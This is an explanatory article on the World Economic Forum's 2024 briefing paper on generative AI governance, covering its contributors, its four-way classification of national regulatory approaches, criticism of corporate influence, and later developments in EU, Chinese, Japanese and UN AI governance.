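# The World Economic Forum's "Generative AI Governance: Shaping a Collective Global Future" (2024)

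## What is the paper, and who produced it?

The World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance: Shaping a Collective Global Future* (2024) is a 20-page briefing paper on how countries govern artificial intelligence. The Forum published it with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 January 2024. Its contributors sort national approaches into four types and warn that AI rules may split into separate blocs, each expensive to comply with. They want governments to coordinate, make their technical standards compatible and keep regulation flexible, and they want poorer countries to have access to AI and a part in governing it. The paper's recommendations are not binding on governments or companies.

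The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit organisation founded by Klaus Schwab and based outside Geneva. It is best known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. Its stated purpose is public-private cooperation, and it cannot make law. The paper came from one of its membership groups, the AI Governance Alliance (the Alliance), which has since become the AI Global Alliance.

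Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, code or other content from patterns learned in training data. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and voluntary practices that guide how people build and use AI. A multistakeholder process includes companies, academics and civil society as well as governments. The paper's central aim is jurisdictional interoperability, which its contributors never define. Roughly, it means that different countries' rules are compatible enough that complying with one country's rules helps with complying with another's. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets organisations test a product under supervision and agreed conditions. "Global South" usually means lower-income and historically less powerful countries. The paper's own list is Sub-Saharan Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, the South Pacific, and some of Central and South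 Asia.

### From San Francisco to Davos

The paper originated in a summit that the Forum and AI Commons, a non-profit, held in San Francisco on 26–28 April 2023, about five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to the Forum's *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023), the four co-chairs came from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, IBM, LinkedIn and AI Commons. More than 100 people took part, and in June the Forum published their points of agreement as *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023). The name comes from the Presidio, the San Francisco district where the Forum has its technology centre.

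Of the 30 recommendations, 16 concern the development and release of models, five open innovation and international collaboration, and nine social progress. Much of the later paper already appears here in short form. They include proposals for developers and regulators to cooperate on sandboxes (recommendation 15), for standards bodies to work across borders and include every region (20), for policy-makers to consider a global AI governance initiative (21), and for wider access to AI in developing countries (29).

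The January 2024 briefing paper leaves out one of the summit's proposals. Recommendation 13 calls for step-by-step review of AI models before and after release, as in clinical trials or car manufacturing, with an independent auditor or international agency in charge and possibly a licensing system. The paper, published seven months after the summit, recommends no auditor, licence or new agency, so its recommendations on enforcement are weaker than those of the summit's participants.

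The World Economic Forum (2023) launched the Alliance on 15 June 2023 with three areas of work: safe systems and technologies, sustainable applications and transformation, and resilient governance and regulation. The launch announcement included endorsements from senior figures at Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM, but none from a government or a civil society group.

Its members met in San Francisco in November 2023, with more than 200 leaders present. The World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023) records that participants called for a robust international framework for AI governance. They discussed interoperable regulation and harmonised standards, and how countries without their own models could get data, cloud services and computing power. The paper appeared two months later, with one half on regulation and standards and the other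 on access to these resources.

The Forum released the paper at Davos with two companion papers. The accompanying press release (World Economic Forum, 2024) goes further than the paper in some ways. It mentions a need for new institutional frameworks and "multilateral controls", and neither phrase occurs in the paper. It also misquotes the title as "Shaping Our Collective Global Future".

IBM Consulting was the partner for both companion papers. The technical one, the World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), follows a generative model from data collection through building, release and adaptation to use. It divides responsibility among the people who create models, adapt them, use them directly and use applications built on them. Its main advice is to add safeguards as early as possible, which software engineers call "shifting left".

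The World Economic Forum's *Unlocking Value from Generative AI* (2024) is for managers. Its contributors propose that an organisation assess each possible use of the technology for business impact, operational readiness and investment strategy before expanding that use. They then discuss who is accountable for the results and how to deal with effects on the workforce.

### The contributors

The governance paper has no named authors. Its list of contributors begins with three Forum staff (Benjamin Larsen, Cathy Li and Karla Yee Amezaga) and six Alliance "project fellows", all of whom worked for Accenture. These nine presumably did most of the drafting. Five more Accenture employees appear in the acknowledgements, and the company's chief corporate and government affairs officer belonged to the working group that reviewed the text.

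The Forum describes its method in one sentence, which mentions interviews, discussions, workshops and research. The Forum does not say how many interviews it held, whom it interviewed, or why it chose the countries it compares. A working group later commented on drafts.

According to a disclaimer in the paper, its findings came from a process that the Forum "facilitated and endorsed", but they do not necessarily represent the views of the Forum or of all its members and partners. According to a second disclaimer, they do not necessarily reflect the views of the individuals or organisations listed as contributors either. So a reader cannot take any particular sentence as the position of Google, the German government or even the Forum.

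The working group had 85 members. The table counts each member once, under the employer printed beside their name in the paper's list.

| Type of employer | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 37 | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Tencent, BP, Visa |
| Trade associations | 1 | NASSCOM, for India's software industry |
| National governments and the European Parliament | 14 | Brazil, Estonia, Japan, United Arab Emirates |
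| Intergovernmental organisations | 2 | UNICEF, INTERPOL |
| Universities and research institutes | 15 | Columbia, National University of Singapore, RIKEN |
| Non-profit organisations | 16 | Center for AI Safety, WITNESS, The Future Society |

Companies here include law firms, banks and investors, and non-profits include think tanks and a newsroom. Companies are the largest group, at 44 per cent. About half of their 37 representatives worked in public policy, government affairs, corporate affairs or the general counsel's office. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the companies.

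The list is more lopsided by region. If members are counted by where their employer is based, leaving out the two intergovernmental bodies, 46 worked for organisations in the United States or Canada, 19 in Europe, nine in East and South-East Asia or Australia, three in the Gulf, two in Armenia and Azerbaijan, two in Latin America, one in India and one in Rwanda. A few multinational employers could be classified differently (these totals count PwC as British and ActiveFence as American), which would shift the figures by one or two. At most four of the 85 members worked for organisations in the Global South as the paper defines it.

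The government members are also an odd selection for a paper about global coordination. The list includes two officials from Switzerland but none from the United States, China, India or the United Kingdom. The European Parliament's member was an aide to Dragoș Tudorache, one of its lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act.

### The dispute over company influence

It is easy to object to a body in which companies help write advice on rules for companies. Harris Gleckman of the University of Massachusetts Boston raised this objection against the Forum itself in *Multi-stakeholder Governance Seeks to Dislodge Multilateralism* (2013), published by the Carnegie Council. He was writing about the Global Redesign Initiative, a Forum project of 2009–2010 which proposed that mixed groups of companies, governments, academics and civil society take over some of the work of intergovernmental bodies.

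Gleckman distinguished between consulting such groups and letting them govern. If they governed, he argued, multinational companies would have a large say in defining the problem, somebody would pick the participants without public review, decisions would lack the protections for minorities that international bodies have built up, and nobody would have to carry out the result. He also noted that the Forum's expert councils kept their agendas private and did not explain how they had reached their conclusions, beyond the remark that a report might not reflect every member's view.

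Gleckman's points apply only partly to the Alliance. It consults and publishes, which makes it the milder case by his own distinction, and his fourth point barely applies to a paper that contains no decisions. His second point does apply, because the paper contains no explanation of how the Forum chose the 85. His remark about the councils, made ten years earlier, also fits the paper's disclaimers almost exactly.

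His first point, about defining the problem, is harder to judge. The executive summary presents fragmented regulation chiefly as a matter of "prohibitive complexity and compliance costs", which is how a multinational company would experience it. On the dispute over how much developers should disclose about training data, the paper cites only a position document that Workday, a software company represented in the working group, wrote for the EU's negotiations. But the contributors also cite several of the industry's fiercest critics, acknowledge the complaint that standards shift regulatory power to private actors, and mention the fear that companies will capture regulators by taking part in sandboxes. The paper includes neither earlier drafts nor the members' comments, so we can't tell which of the listed members actually shaped the text.

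Research on the AI industry gives more reason for worry, although it concerns corporate influence in general and not the Forum. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms by which companies bend regulation to their own interest, and manually identified 249 instances in 100 news articles. The two most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and the evasion or contentious reading of existing law. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The study, which they present as descriptive, documents the forms that influence takes but does not measure how far companies succeed.

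The usual reply is that regulators need the firms because the firms have the knowledge and run the systems. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief that also deals with the private sector in general, reports that industry developed nearly 90 per cent of the most notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier. Public bodies cannot see much of what happens inside the leading developers. The brief finds that governments still have the authority to set the rules, while the companies' capabilities determine what happens in practice.

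The Forum has since made a similar case about security. Open Magazine's *AI and Geopolitical Conflicts Are Rewriting Global Security Rules, Warns WEF* (2026) reported in September that the Forum had called for lasting partnerships between governments and technology companies, because the companies control so much of the technology. The Forum also warned that closer ties could create new weaknesses, according to the article.

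The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it supports a narrower arrangement than the Alliance's. If companies are invited for their technical knowledge, we would expect them to be represented by engineers and safety researchers, but about half of the Alliance's company members were policy or legal staff. The NYU Center on International Cooperation itself finds that existing ways of involving firms lack the transparency that oversight needs. The fact that states make the final decisions doesn't fully answer the objection either. Birhane and colleagues count governments among the parties to capture, and cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which officials drafted with industry participation and weakened at each stage until its human-rights protections were optional. Whether a multistakeholder group does harm depends a good deal on whether the governments that read its advice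 also hear from others.

### What the Alliance became

The Alliance changed its name late in 2025. In September of that year, the World Economic Forum's *Research reveals 9 essential plays to govern AI responsibly* (2025) still called it the AI Governance Alliance. By December the Forum was using "AI Global Alliance", for instance in the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both names abbreviate to AIGA. The history in the World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* does not mention the change. Its timeline says the "AI Global Alliance" launched in June 2023, although the body did not yet have that name then or when the 2024 paper came out.

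The alliance has grown since the briefing papers came out, when the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance* reported more than 250 members from over 200 organisations. The history page now lists 603 members from more than 500 organisations, while the home page, the World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance*, lists over 1,200 individual members and over 600 organisations. Neither page is dated, and the difference between their figures may come from different ways of counting.

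The three original workstreams have become seven. Governance and regulation is still one of them, and successors to the other two cover frontier AI systems and the transformation of industries. The four new workstreams cover national and regional competitiveness, "AI-first" companies, energy, and MINDS, an award programme for organisations that have used AI successfully. In June 2026 the World Economic Forum (2026) announced the third group of MINDS winners, made up of 26 organisations.

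Sorting the catalogue entries in the World Economic Forum's *Our Reports* by the main subject of their descriptions gives a rough test of whether the emphasis moved from governance to adoption. The catalogue has seven entries up to the end of 2024, counting the three briefing papers as one. Six are mainly about governance or responsible use, including the October 2024 white paper "Governance in the Age of Generative AI". The seventh introduces AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

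Only three of the twelve entries from January 2025 to June 2026 are mainly about governance. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* is a playbook for responsible AI, and the Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) is the first of two guides to controlling AI agents. The other nine entries concern business transformation, energy, infrastructure or national competitiveness. They include "Blueprint for Intelligent Economies", the Forum's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (2026), which advises countries on where to invest, and a nine-report series on AI in particular industries. Consulting firms were partners on eleven of the twelve entries, and Accenture was a partner on five.

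The emphasis shifted before the name changed. The series on industries and the "Blueprint" both appeared in January 2025, when the Alliance still had "Governance" in its title. The sorting is crude, since a report on business transformation may contain a chapter on oversight. There was also a second change, which the totals don't show. The three later governance reports are mostly about how an organisation should control its own systems. The January 2024 paper was about public regulation, and the last entry mainly on that subject is the white paper of October 2024.

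The Forum would probably disagree that governance and competitiveness conflict. In March 2026, the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described AI governance as "becoming a competitiveness strategy" because governments increasingly see coordinated standards as a tool for growth. It also described global coordination as still critical. The governance workstream continues. The Forum's *Resilient AI Governance and Regulation* reports that it has more than 120 participants from industry, government, academia and civil society, and lists the October 2024 white paper and the 2025 playbook as its key achievements.

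## How does it classify national approaches, and does the classification hold?

The contributors compare countries in two ways. They ask what kind of approach a country takes, which can start from risks, rules, principles or outcomes, and whether it relies on existing laws and authorities or creates new ones. Only the first comparison has a table in the World Economic Forum's paper. In slightly shortened form, it reads:

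| Approach | Definition | Benefits | Drawbacks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | Ranks AI systems by the harm they could cause | Fits the application; proportionate; can change as risks change | Complex to assess and enforce; may keep newcomers out of high-risk markets | EU AI Act (provisional agreement, 2023) |
| Rules-based | Sets detailed requirements for AI systems | May reduce complexity; allows consistent enforcement | Rigidity can raise costs; enforcement may be unreliable | China's Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) |
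| Principles-based | Sets general principles and leaves organisations to interpret them | Meant to foster innovation; adaptable; can spread good practice | Inconsistent interpretation; unpredictable compliance; impractical enforcement; open to abuse | Canada's voluntary code of conduct (2023) |
| Outcomes-based | Sets measurable results and leaves the method open | Efficient; flexible; meant to foster innovation; can be cheap to comply with | Outcomes can be vague; accountability can become diffuse; little control over process | Japan's guidelines for implementing AI principles (2022) |

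The contributors cite no sources for these benefits and drawbacks, but other research supports several of them. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, argue that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier and less expensive to enforce than general principles, but that they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who does not yet know which behaviour would best serve the regulation's purpose.

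Some evidence also suggests that classifying risks is hard. Al-Maamari (2025), in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, cites a study of more than 100 AI systems by the appliedAI Institute for Europe. The institute classified 18 per cent of them as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk, but could not classify the remaining 40 per cent.

The second comparison, between existing law and new instruments, gets much less space. The contributors note that governments have to reconcile AI policy with existing law on privacy, human rights, intellectual property and online safety, and that their instruments range from binding law to voluntary guidance. They never sort countries on this basis, though doing so would have told the reader something about who enforces the rules. For example, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United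 Kingdom's government asks existing regulators to apply five general principles within their current mandates. The privacy and financial regulators each cover their own field, and there is no general AI regulator, so the arrangement depends on whether the existing bodies have enough staff and legal authority.

### Testing the categories on the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the paper's example of a risk-based approach, and it does sort AI systems by risk, into four levels according to the European Commission's web page *AI Act*. The Act bans practices with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk uses, such as scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan, are legal but must meet strict requirements. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. Minimal-risk systems have no obligations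 under these tiers.

If a company sells software that sorts job applicants' CVs, the software falls into the second level because recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. So far, the law works as the paper's risk-based column describes.

The company then has to comply with a long list of requirements. Gutiérrez (2026), in *Governing AI*, a brief for legislators published by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, goes through them. The company must:

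- run a risk management system;
- use high-quality data for training and testing;
- write technical documentation and keep it current;
- have the software record events automatically in logs;
- make the system clear enough for customers to use correctly;
- allow for effective human oversight;
- reach an adequate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

According to Fry's *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), the system also has to pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale, and the company has to enter it in an EU database. Fines for breaking these obligations can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. All this matches the WEF paper's definition of a rules-based approach, which involves detailed and specific requirements. The last item on the list also partly fits the outcomes-based column, since it names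 a result and leaves the method open.

The Act fits more than one column because the columns describe different aspects of a law. "Risk-based" describes how a law determines which systems carry duties. "Rules-based" and "principles-based" describe how precisely it words those duties, and "outcomes-based" describes whether a duty concerns the result or the procedure. Lawmakers have to decide all of these, so a law placed in one column can also fit others.

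China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the rules-based example, also have a risk-based element. Article 3 calls for "classified and graded supervision" of these services, in the translation on Digital Watch. The law firm Han Kun (2023) suggested that the EU's draft risk levels may have inspired this wording.

The contributors call the four approaches "not mutually exclusive" and expect most countries to end up with hybrids. In an endnote, they suggest that a country could use a risk-based approach for predictable risks and an outcomes-based approach for unpredictable ones.

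This answers the objection that the EU is in the wrong column, but it makes the table less useful. If most countries belong in several columns, one example per column shows little about how any of them governs AI. The combination in the endnote is also doubtful, because an outcomes-based rule needs a measurable result specified in advance, which is hardest to provide for harms that nobody has predicted.

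Schuett and colleagues treat two of the columns, rules and principles, as the ends of a spectrum, which is a better way to think about them. They argue that the right level of detail can differ between requirements and change over time. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, they recommend starting mainly with principles and adding detail as regulators learn more.

Another problem with the risk-based column is that its label covers very different practices. Fry compares meat safety in the EU with financial supervision in Australia. Under the meat rules, farmers and abattoirs share information about hazards, and signs of a risk in an animal or carcass lead to further examination. Risk there means danger to public health, which inspectors can measure by testing for bacteria such as Salmonella. The Australian regulator instead expects each financial firm to have three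 layers of control: managers who handle risks, specialists who check the managers, and independent reviewers who check the whole system. Fry concludes that no agreed set of practices makes regulation "risk-based". Regulators who use the term share some tasks, such as deciding who is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, but they can carry these out quite differently. Fry adds that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate the probability or the size of the harm, in which case it is unclear what a ranking by risk would be based on.

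### What the four labels hide

The classification's most important omission is whether a rule is legally binding. The EU AI Act and China's Interim Measures are binding, while Canada's code and Japan's guidelines are voluntary. The table therefore conflates how detailed the requirements are with their legal force. "Impractical enforcement", for instance, is an obvious weakness of a voluntary code, but principles can be mandatory. Schuett and colleagues want governments to adopt mandatory principles and monitor developers' compliance closely.

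Prabhakar and colleagues, who compare seven countries and the EU, record legal force separately from level of detail because detailed rules are not always binding. Singapore, for example, has published detailed frameworks for managing AI, but they are not binding and create no penalties. A scheme that looked only at detail would put Singapore close to countries with strict laws. Prabhakar and colleagues also assess each government's whole collection of laws, guidance and programmes instead of its best-known document. This matters for countries such as Canada, which the Forum's paper represents in its table by a voluntary code, although it mentions on the next page that Canada was also working on AI legislation.

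UNESCO's classification is longer. Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor at the University of Los Andes in Colombia, drafted it for a public consultation, Gutiérrez (2024), and revised it for the 2026 brief after more than 100 submissions from 36 countries and territories. It runs roughly from the lightest approach to the most demanding:

1. stating principles;
2. referring to technical standards;
3. experimenting, for instance through regulatory sandboxes;
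4. supporting AI with training, infrastructure and research;
5. requiring transparency;
6. adapting existing laws;
7. setting duties according to risk;
8. creating or protecting individual rights;
9. imposing liability and penalties.

Only principles and risk appear on both the Forum's list and Gutiérrez's. Gutiérrez has no separate category for rules or outcomes, but he includes the adaptation of existing law, which the Forum's contributors left out of their table. Colombia adapted its existing law in 2025, when it raised the criminal penalty for impersonating someone using AI. He also includes rights and liability, which the Forum's four labels don't cover. The rights category matters because some civil society groups object to risk-based laws on principle, arguing that human rights apply whatever level of risk a regulator assigns to a system.

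Gutiérrez uses more categories, but they still overlap. The EU AI Act appears under five of his nine headings (standards, sandboxes, transparency, risk and liability), and he accepts that most AI regulation combines several approaches. His list is still more informative than the Forum's, because the "liability" heading directs readers to the Act's fines, which the label "risk-based" does not indicate. But his list covers only laws and bills from national or supranational legislatures. Of the Forum paper's four examples, only the EU AI Act qualifies, since Chinese ministries issued the Interim Measures and the other two are voluntary. The Forum's scheme is cruder, but it can include the guidance and executive action that make up much of AI governance.

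### Changes since 2023

When the paper came out, the EU AI Act was a provisional agreement. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its first bans took effect in February 2025. The duties in the CV example do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them through an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026 and published in its Official Journal on 24 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (last updated October 2026).

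The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier than expected burden on companies to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national governance and conformity assessment. The amendment also added a ninth ban, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. By late 2026, the paper's main example of risk-based law had its risk levels and bans in place, but most of its detailed rules for high-risk systems were still at least a year from taking effect.

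China's Interim Measures are still in force. The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed the required filing by 31 October, 133 of them in the previous two months. Another 955 applications, which use already filed models, had completed a simpler registration. Applications already online must show which model they use and its filing or registration number.

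China has added other AI rules since the Measures. Prabhakar and colleagues list labelling requirements for AI-generated content from September 2025 and AI provisions in the Cybersecurity Law from January 2026, though China had no general AI law by mid-August 2026. In July, Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) described a draft revision of China's rules on internet services. Among other things, the revision would forbid companies to force users to accept AI services, and it would add a section on these services.

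Japan has moved furthest from the paper's classification. Its AI Promotion Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, the government can request information, issue guidance and publicly disclose non-compliance, but the Act contains no fines or criminal penalties for private companies. Gutiérrez classifies the Act as support for AI because it promotes research, shared infrastructure and training. Japan now has a statute with little coercive power, a combination that none of the paper's four columns covers.

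The contributors also discuss the United States and India without assigning either to a column. They describe President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told federal agencies to develop standards and guidance driven by risk management. The new administration revoked it in January 2025, about a year after the paper's publication, and a second order called for a plan for American leadership in AI and the removal of barriers to development. The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 actions. By mid-August 2026 the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, as Prabhakar and colleagues report, and many of the binding rules for particular uses came from the states. A classification of the United States based on the 2023 order, its best-known document, would have been out of date within about a year of the paper's publication.

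India has changed less. "Generative AI Governance" reported that India's government had weighed a non-regulatory approach, and the AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary and deliberately light. The guidelines propose a database of AI incidents and a safety institute. That month India also issued detailed rules under its 2023 data protection law, whose main duties are due to take effect in phases. Companies that use personal data in AI therefore face binding obligations even though India has no AI statute.

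### Two debates about generative AI

In a second table, the contributors set out two of the disputes over generative AI that cut across all these categories. For each side, they give a sample position with arguments for and against it, this time with many citations. They do not take a side in either dispute.

The first debate is whether policy should focus on existential risk or on harms that AI already causes. Those who put existential risk first argue that advanced autonomous systems threaten humanity and that, without enough caution, people could irreversibly lose control of them. They also argue that starting with the biggest questions would support trustworthy AI and might even prevent overregulation. Critics, including the researchers Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, reply that these risks are speculative and that focusing on them draws money and regulators' attention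 away from harms that scientists have studied.

Those who prioritise present harms argue that these are urgent and fall hardest on marginalised people. They also expect that dealing with known harms will help with hypothetical later ones. The objection is that traditional policy goals may not cover long-term risks, in which case nobody would be working on them.

Each side claims that work on its own problem also helps with the other. If either is right, the choice is less stark than it looks in the table, and the remaining dispute is over limited money and attention. The contributors do not examine whether work on one problem helps with the other.

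Legislators have since tended to regulate both. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has one category for "high-impact" AI in areas with serious consequences for people and another for "high-performance" AI, as Prabhakar and colleagues explain. The second category depends partly on a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so a system can qualify because of its scale, regardless of its use. The EU AI Act similarly bans specific harmful practices and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce systemic risks. The British government chose a narrower focus in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and concentrated its public mandate on serious security risks.

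The second debate is about how governments should treat open-source and closed-source AI. Developers of open models let others download and modify them, while developers of closed models control access. In practice, access falls on a spectrum between the two, an idea the contributors take from the Presidio AI Framework.

Supporters of open models say that openness widens access, encourages competition and lets outside researchers study a model's risks, including bias against marginalised groups. Critics say that it also gives malicious users access, and that developers may be unable to fix flaws in copies they no longer control. Supporters of closed models say that developers can fix flaws, add safety features and guard against dangerous future capabilities. They also mention protecting commercial intellectual property, which benefits the developer more than the public. Critics object that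 closed models concentrate power and knowledge in a few rich organisations and leave everyone else dependent on them. The contributors cite the same talk by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, for both the security case for closed models and the worry about concentrated power.

Competition from China has since weakened one argument for closed models. By mid-2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, independent assessments put leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba among the developers, and all four have released models that anyone can download. If downloadable models stay that close behind, an American company that keeps a dangerous capability closed delays its spread by months but probably cannot prevent it. The delay may still be useful, since it gives others time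 to prepare defences. The objection about repairing flaws is as strong as it was in 2024, because developers still cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

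## How would it keep national rules compatible, and has that happened?

The World Economic Forum's paper makes its case for cooperation in only a few sentences. The contributors expect uncoordinated national rules to split the world into separate regulatory spheres, which would raise compliance costs and weaken public trust in generative AI. They recommend coordination, compatible standards and flexible regulation.

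The step about costs is plausible, but the paper gives no estimate and no example of a company that delayed or cancelled a product because of conflicting rules. Later evidence is mostly anecdotal. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, complained that firms that operate globally face a much heavier compliance burden, according to the automatic transcript of a July 2026 meeting, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Infosys has an interest in lower costs, and the burden has not stopped it from operating globally.

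The step from common rules to greater trust is weaker. People in Japan may trust a chatbot because a Japanese authority has checked it, whatever the rules are in Brazil. Common rules could even reduce trust if governments settled on the weakest version.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, gave a fuller argument at the July meeting. When rules diverge, developers can move to countries with weak oversight, and it can be hard to establish who is responsible for harm that crosses borders. Small firms struggle most with the paperwork. Governments with little expertise may have to copy a powerful country's framework even if it suits them badly. Much of his argument concerns protecting the public, so governments have a reason to cooperate even if compliance turns out to be affordable.

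### One model in three markets

In practice, interoperability could mean quite different arrangements. Suppose a developer wants to offer the same chat model in the EU, China and Japan, and each authority wants evidence that the model rarely gives dangerous instructions. (This is a simplification, since the real duties differ and some are voluntary.)

| Arrangement | What the developer has to do | What can still differ |
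|---|---|---|
| No coordination | Run three different tests and write three reports | Everything |
| Shared technical standard | Use one test method, though each authority may want its own laboratory to repeat the test | Approved laboratories, pass marks, other duties |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Have one approved laboratory test the model once | Pass marks, other duties |
| Identical law | Meet one set of duties | Interpretation and enforcement |

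Suppose the laboratory finds that the model gives a dangerous answer to one in 500 hostile prompts. Under mutual recognition, all three authorities accept that figure. An authority whose limit is one in 100 will admit the model, but an authority whose limit is one in 1,000 will not. The developer saves the cost of two tests, and each government still decides how much risk to accept, which it could not do under identical laws.

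The contributors probably have the two middle arrangements in mind, since they recommend compatible standards and expect countries to keep different approaches. At the July meeting, a facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, described a similar aim by comparing national rules to electrical sockets, which differ between countries but still let travellers charge their laptops with an adapter. The facilitator said that identical rules are neither realistic nor entirely necessary.

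Legal terms are harder to adapt than plugs because the same term can mean different things in different rules. Ahmed gave the example of transparency. He said that in the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) it means that a model must be explainable, while under the EU AI Act it means that a company must have evidence such as system logs. A developer could therefore satisfy one requirement and fail the other. Infosys used an AI model to try to match such requirements and found that the comparison was useful only once it went down two or three levels, to the individual controls.

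### Coordination among governments and others

The contributors want governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected communities to work together on AI policy by assessing AI's social and economic effects, examining how well regulation works, and agreeing on priorities. The paper does not say who should organise this, and it sets no deadline or measure of success.

The paper's examples of coordination also fall short of compatible law. Two of them, UNICEF's guidance on AI for children and INTERPOL's toolkit for police forces, offer advice. The paper also cites the Bletchley Declaration, signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, as a sign of growing consensus on the need for regulation. But as the paper describes it, the signatories committed to a shared understanding of AI's opportunities and risks, not to regulating it.

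A more useful example is the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which has worked to map where national frameworks are incompatible. The OECD (2026) was still promoting interoperability in June, in a submission to the UN. Japan has done similar work with South-East Asian countries. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told the July meeting that they had compared the G7's Hiroshima Process, which includes a code of conduct for AI developers, with a framework from the regional association ASEAN. He said they found some gaps but far more in common, and attributed most of the gaps to social or cultural differences. The contributors recommended this kind of comparison. But the Hiroshima code is voluntary, so the findings are weak evidence of whether binding laws would match as well.

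The paper also credits the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI and the Forum's own Alliance with a "critical role" in these discussions. The UN has since created two successors to that temporary body: a scientific panel that assesses the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. Both stem from the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, as Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* and IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance* explain. There is no basis for crediting the Forum's paper with either.

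The Dialogue shares the paper's aim, as the United Nations lists "interoperability and compatibility" of governance approaches among the Dialogue's themes. The first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

The session produced little that a regulator could apply. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence". One was that nobody can govern AI alone and that cooperation is needed to advance "inclusive and interoperable approaches". Governments agreed that compatibility is desirable, which the Forum's contributors had assumed two and a half years earlier.

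The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the Dialogue's main strength, including every country, gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement harder. In the consultations, governments ranked building capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports. Time is also limited, because the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, although the scientific panel has a three-year remit.

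### The split between the United States and China

During the UN talks, the two leading AI powers were building their own groups. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and global governance to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony, but WAICO runs alongside the UN process and none of its founding signatories is a major Western democracy, as Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes.

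Opinions differ on how much WAICO matters. Participants in a Brookings discussion that month said it was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that it had few African members. The second point is doubtful, since Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts ten African countries among the 29. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO had 38 founding members by then, that China was the first to approve the agreement, and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

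The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including the EU, after the initiative's June 2026 summit. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

Pax Silica is about supply chains, and WAICO has so far concentrated on helping countries build and use AI, so these groups are not quite the separate regulatory spheres the Forum's contributors feared. Neither has given companies new rules to comply with, and Kazakhstan has joined both. A split over technical standards would be closer to the paper's warning, and some of the Brookings participants thought such a split was possible for AI agents.

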